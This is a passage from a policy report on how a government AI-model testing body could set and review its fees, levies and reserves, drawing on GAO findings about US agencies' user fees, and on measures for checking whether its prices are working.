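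The body can avoid this by charging each developer for the tokens its own test uses. GAO considers individual charges fairer and more efficient, but more expensive to run. For example, billing ships for overtime immigration inspections cost 26% of the money it brought in. Individual charges make more sense when there are few groups of users and their costs differ widely. They would suit the example body well, because it has 20 customers and has to record token use anyway.

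Developers still need a firm price before they commit, so the body could quote the token charge at booking and hold it until the test ends. If token costs doubled with 10 tests already booked, the body would lose $1 million instead of $4 million. A developer that supplies its own tokens would bear the increase under any of these options.

### Forecasts, surpluses and reserves

GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013), a report on unstable fee income, advises agencies to forecast demand from data they already have where possible. The example body could ask developers for their planned release dates every quarter and compare earlier plans with actual releases. If it expected 40 tests and got 30, it would lose $2.5 million in fees. It would save $1.4 million on tokens and outside experts but still have to pay the evaluators it had already hired, leaving it $1.1 million short.

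The body also needs to forecast its levy income, because developers' revenue can grow faster than the cost of testing. The United States charges 0.125% of the value of certain cargo to maintain its harbours. According to GAO, the charge raised over $506 million more in fiscal 2007 than the government spent from it. If the large AI developers' combined revenue doubled, a fixed rate of 0.0156% would raise $62.4 million, twice what the example body needs. The law should therefore limit the levy's total to the body's costs and let the body recalculate the rate each year.

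The body could return a surplus by cutting the next year's levy, as Ofcom does, or put it in a reserve. The law needs to specify which. The Federal Communications Commission had collected about $66 million in excess fees by fiscal 2011, but could not spend the money without permission from Congress. GAO asked Congress in 2012 to decide what to do with it, and Congress had not acted a year later.

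The size of a reserve should depend on the risks it covers. After a recession cut its fee income in 2009, the US patent office planned a reserve of about $700 million, enough for three months of spending. GAO considered the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service's target too high because the agency planned for unlikely events, such as a halt to all inspections. GAO suggests setting a minimum and a maximum for the reserve.

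For the example body, a reasonable minimum reserve is $2.6 million, which would cover the $1.1 million loss from a fall in demand, a $1 million rise in token costs on booked tests and $500,000 to replace one large developer's free tokens. A reasonable maximum is $12.8 million, or three months of spending. That would also cover most of the $15.6 million levy on the largest developer if the developer refused to pay during a court case. Building the maximum reserve over five years would raise the levy rate from 0.0156% to about 0.0169%.

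Fee income can also lead a government to cut the tax money it provides. To prevent this, Congress lets the FDA collect drug fees only in years when Congress has appropriated a minimum amount for drug reviews. FDA officials told GAO that protecting this budget left less money for other work, such as inspecting factories. If the example body could collect its levy only in years when it received its $10 million from taxes, Congress would stop the levy too by cutting the tax money. A safer rule would cap the levy at $31.2 million, adjusted for costs, so that developers would not have to replace the lost tax money.

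### Reviewing the prices

US agencies generally have to review their fees every two years, which is too slow when token costs can double within a year. NIST's encryption programme prepares a case for its fees each year, and the NIST budget office approves the final amounts. The example body could review token costs every quarter and all its costs yearly.

Regular reviews also make large price rises less likely. NIST's fee for a new level 1 product rose from $8,000 in 2019 to $16,000 in 2025 in three steps. The US immigration service raised its fees by an average of 86% in July 2007, and many people rushed to apply before the increase. GAO (2009) reports that applications that July were double the number in June, and that the agency was late in processing 1.47 million of them. Developers might also book early to avoid a price rise, which would lengthen the queue. The body could discourage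 this by phasing in large increases and requiring developers to name a model and release date for each booking.

The people who pay should see the cost figures and have time to comment before a price changes. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service used to put new fees into effect before the comment period had ended, and some payers told GAO that the agency ignored their views. But payers can also have too much influence. GAO's *Federal User Fees*, a report on fees charged by regulators, recommends appropriate involvement of interested groups and publishing information to reduce the appearance of undue influence. An advisory committee for the example body should include developers, researchers and organisations at risk from attacks, such as hospitals. It should discuss costs and service but have no say over test results.

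The June 2026 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would have required CAISI's director to send Congress a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and measures of progress. A better law would also require the report to account for fees and the cost per test, which the draft did not specifically require.

### Warning signs

The example body could use five measures to check whether its prices are working. The trigger levels are rough judgements, and a real body should adjust them after its first year.

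| Problem | Measure | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers stop applying | Number that request a test each year | Below 12, compared with 15 now |
| Queues lengthen before releases | Share of tests finished before the planned release date | Below 90% |
| One payer supplies most of the income | Largest payer's share of income, and the share it could withdraw | Above 40%, or above 5% that it could withdraw |
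| Waivers go unused | Share of researchers' free credits spent by the end of the year | Below 70% |
| Cost per test rises without better findings | Marginal cost per serious new flaw, averaged over three years | 25% above the starting level |

Fewer applications from small developers may mean the price is too high, but some developers may have closed or found a private evaluator. The body should ask developers that stop applying why they stopped.

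Charging fees does not prevent queues. In September 2015, products generally waited less than three months for NIST to start its review, even though companies had to pay first. By September 2020, the queue was about nine months, according to atsec's *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2020), a newsletter from a testing company. The two figures may not measure exactly the same wait, but either would be too long for an AI developer about to release a model.

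A long queue could also allow the release of an untested model. A bill introduced in November 2026 would require government reviews of powerful models within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers could release a model if the government missed the deadline. The body should therefore publish its waiting times. NIST's *Modules In Process* shows which stage each encryption product has reached, if the company and its laboratory agree to list it. AI developers may want to keep unreleased models secret, so the body could publish only the number of tests at each stage.

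The largest developer would pay $15.6 million in levy and $1.25 million for its five tests, together about a third of the example body's income. But it could withhold only the test fees, about 2% of that income, because the levy is compulsory.

Use of free credits can be low even when researchers need them. GAO cites a study of a US tax programme that waived its application fee for people on low incomes. Nearly half of the taxpayers below the poverty line, who should have qualified, did not send in the waiver form. The body should check how many eligible researchers know about the credits, how many start an application and how many finish it.

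Findings are the hardest to measure. If each of the 40 tests has a 10% chance of finding a serious new flaw, the body would find about four a year, at a marginal cost of $2.5 million each. The number could easily vary between one and eight by chance, so the body should average it over three years. The doubling of token costs would raise the cost per flaw to $3.5 million even if the testers worked just as well.

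Developers' own safety documents provide an outside check, though they leave out classified findings. Transformer used these documents to compare AISI with CAISI. If testers find fewer flaws, the cause could be worse testing or safer models. To tell which, a separate team could plant known flaws in a practice model each year and count how many the testers find.
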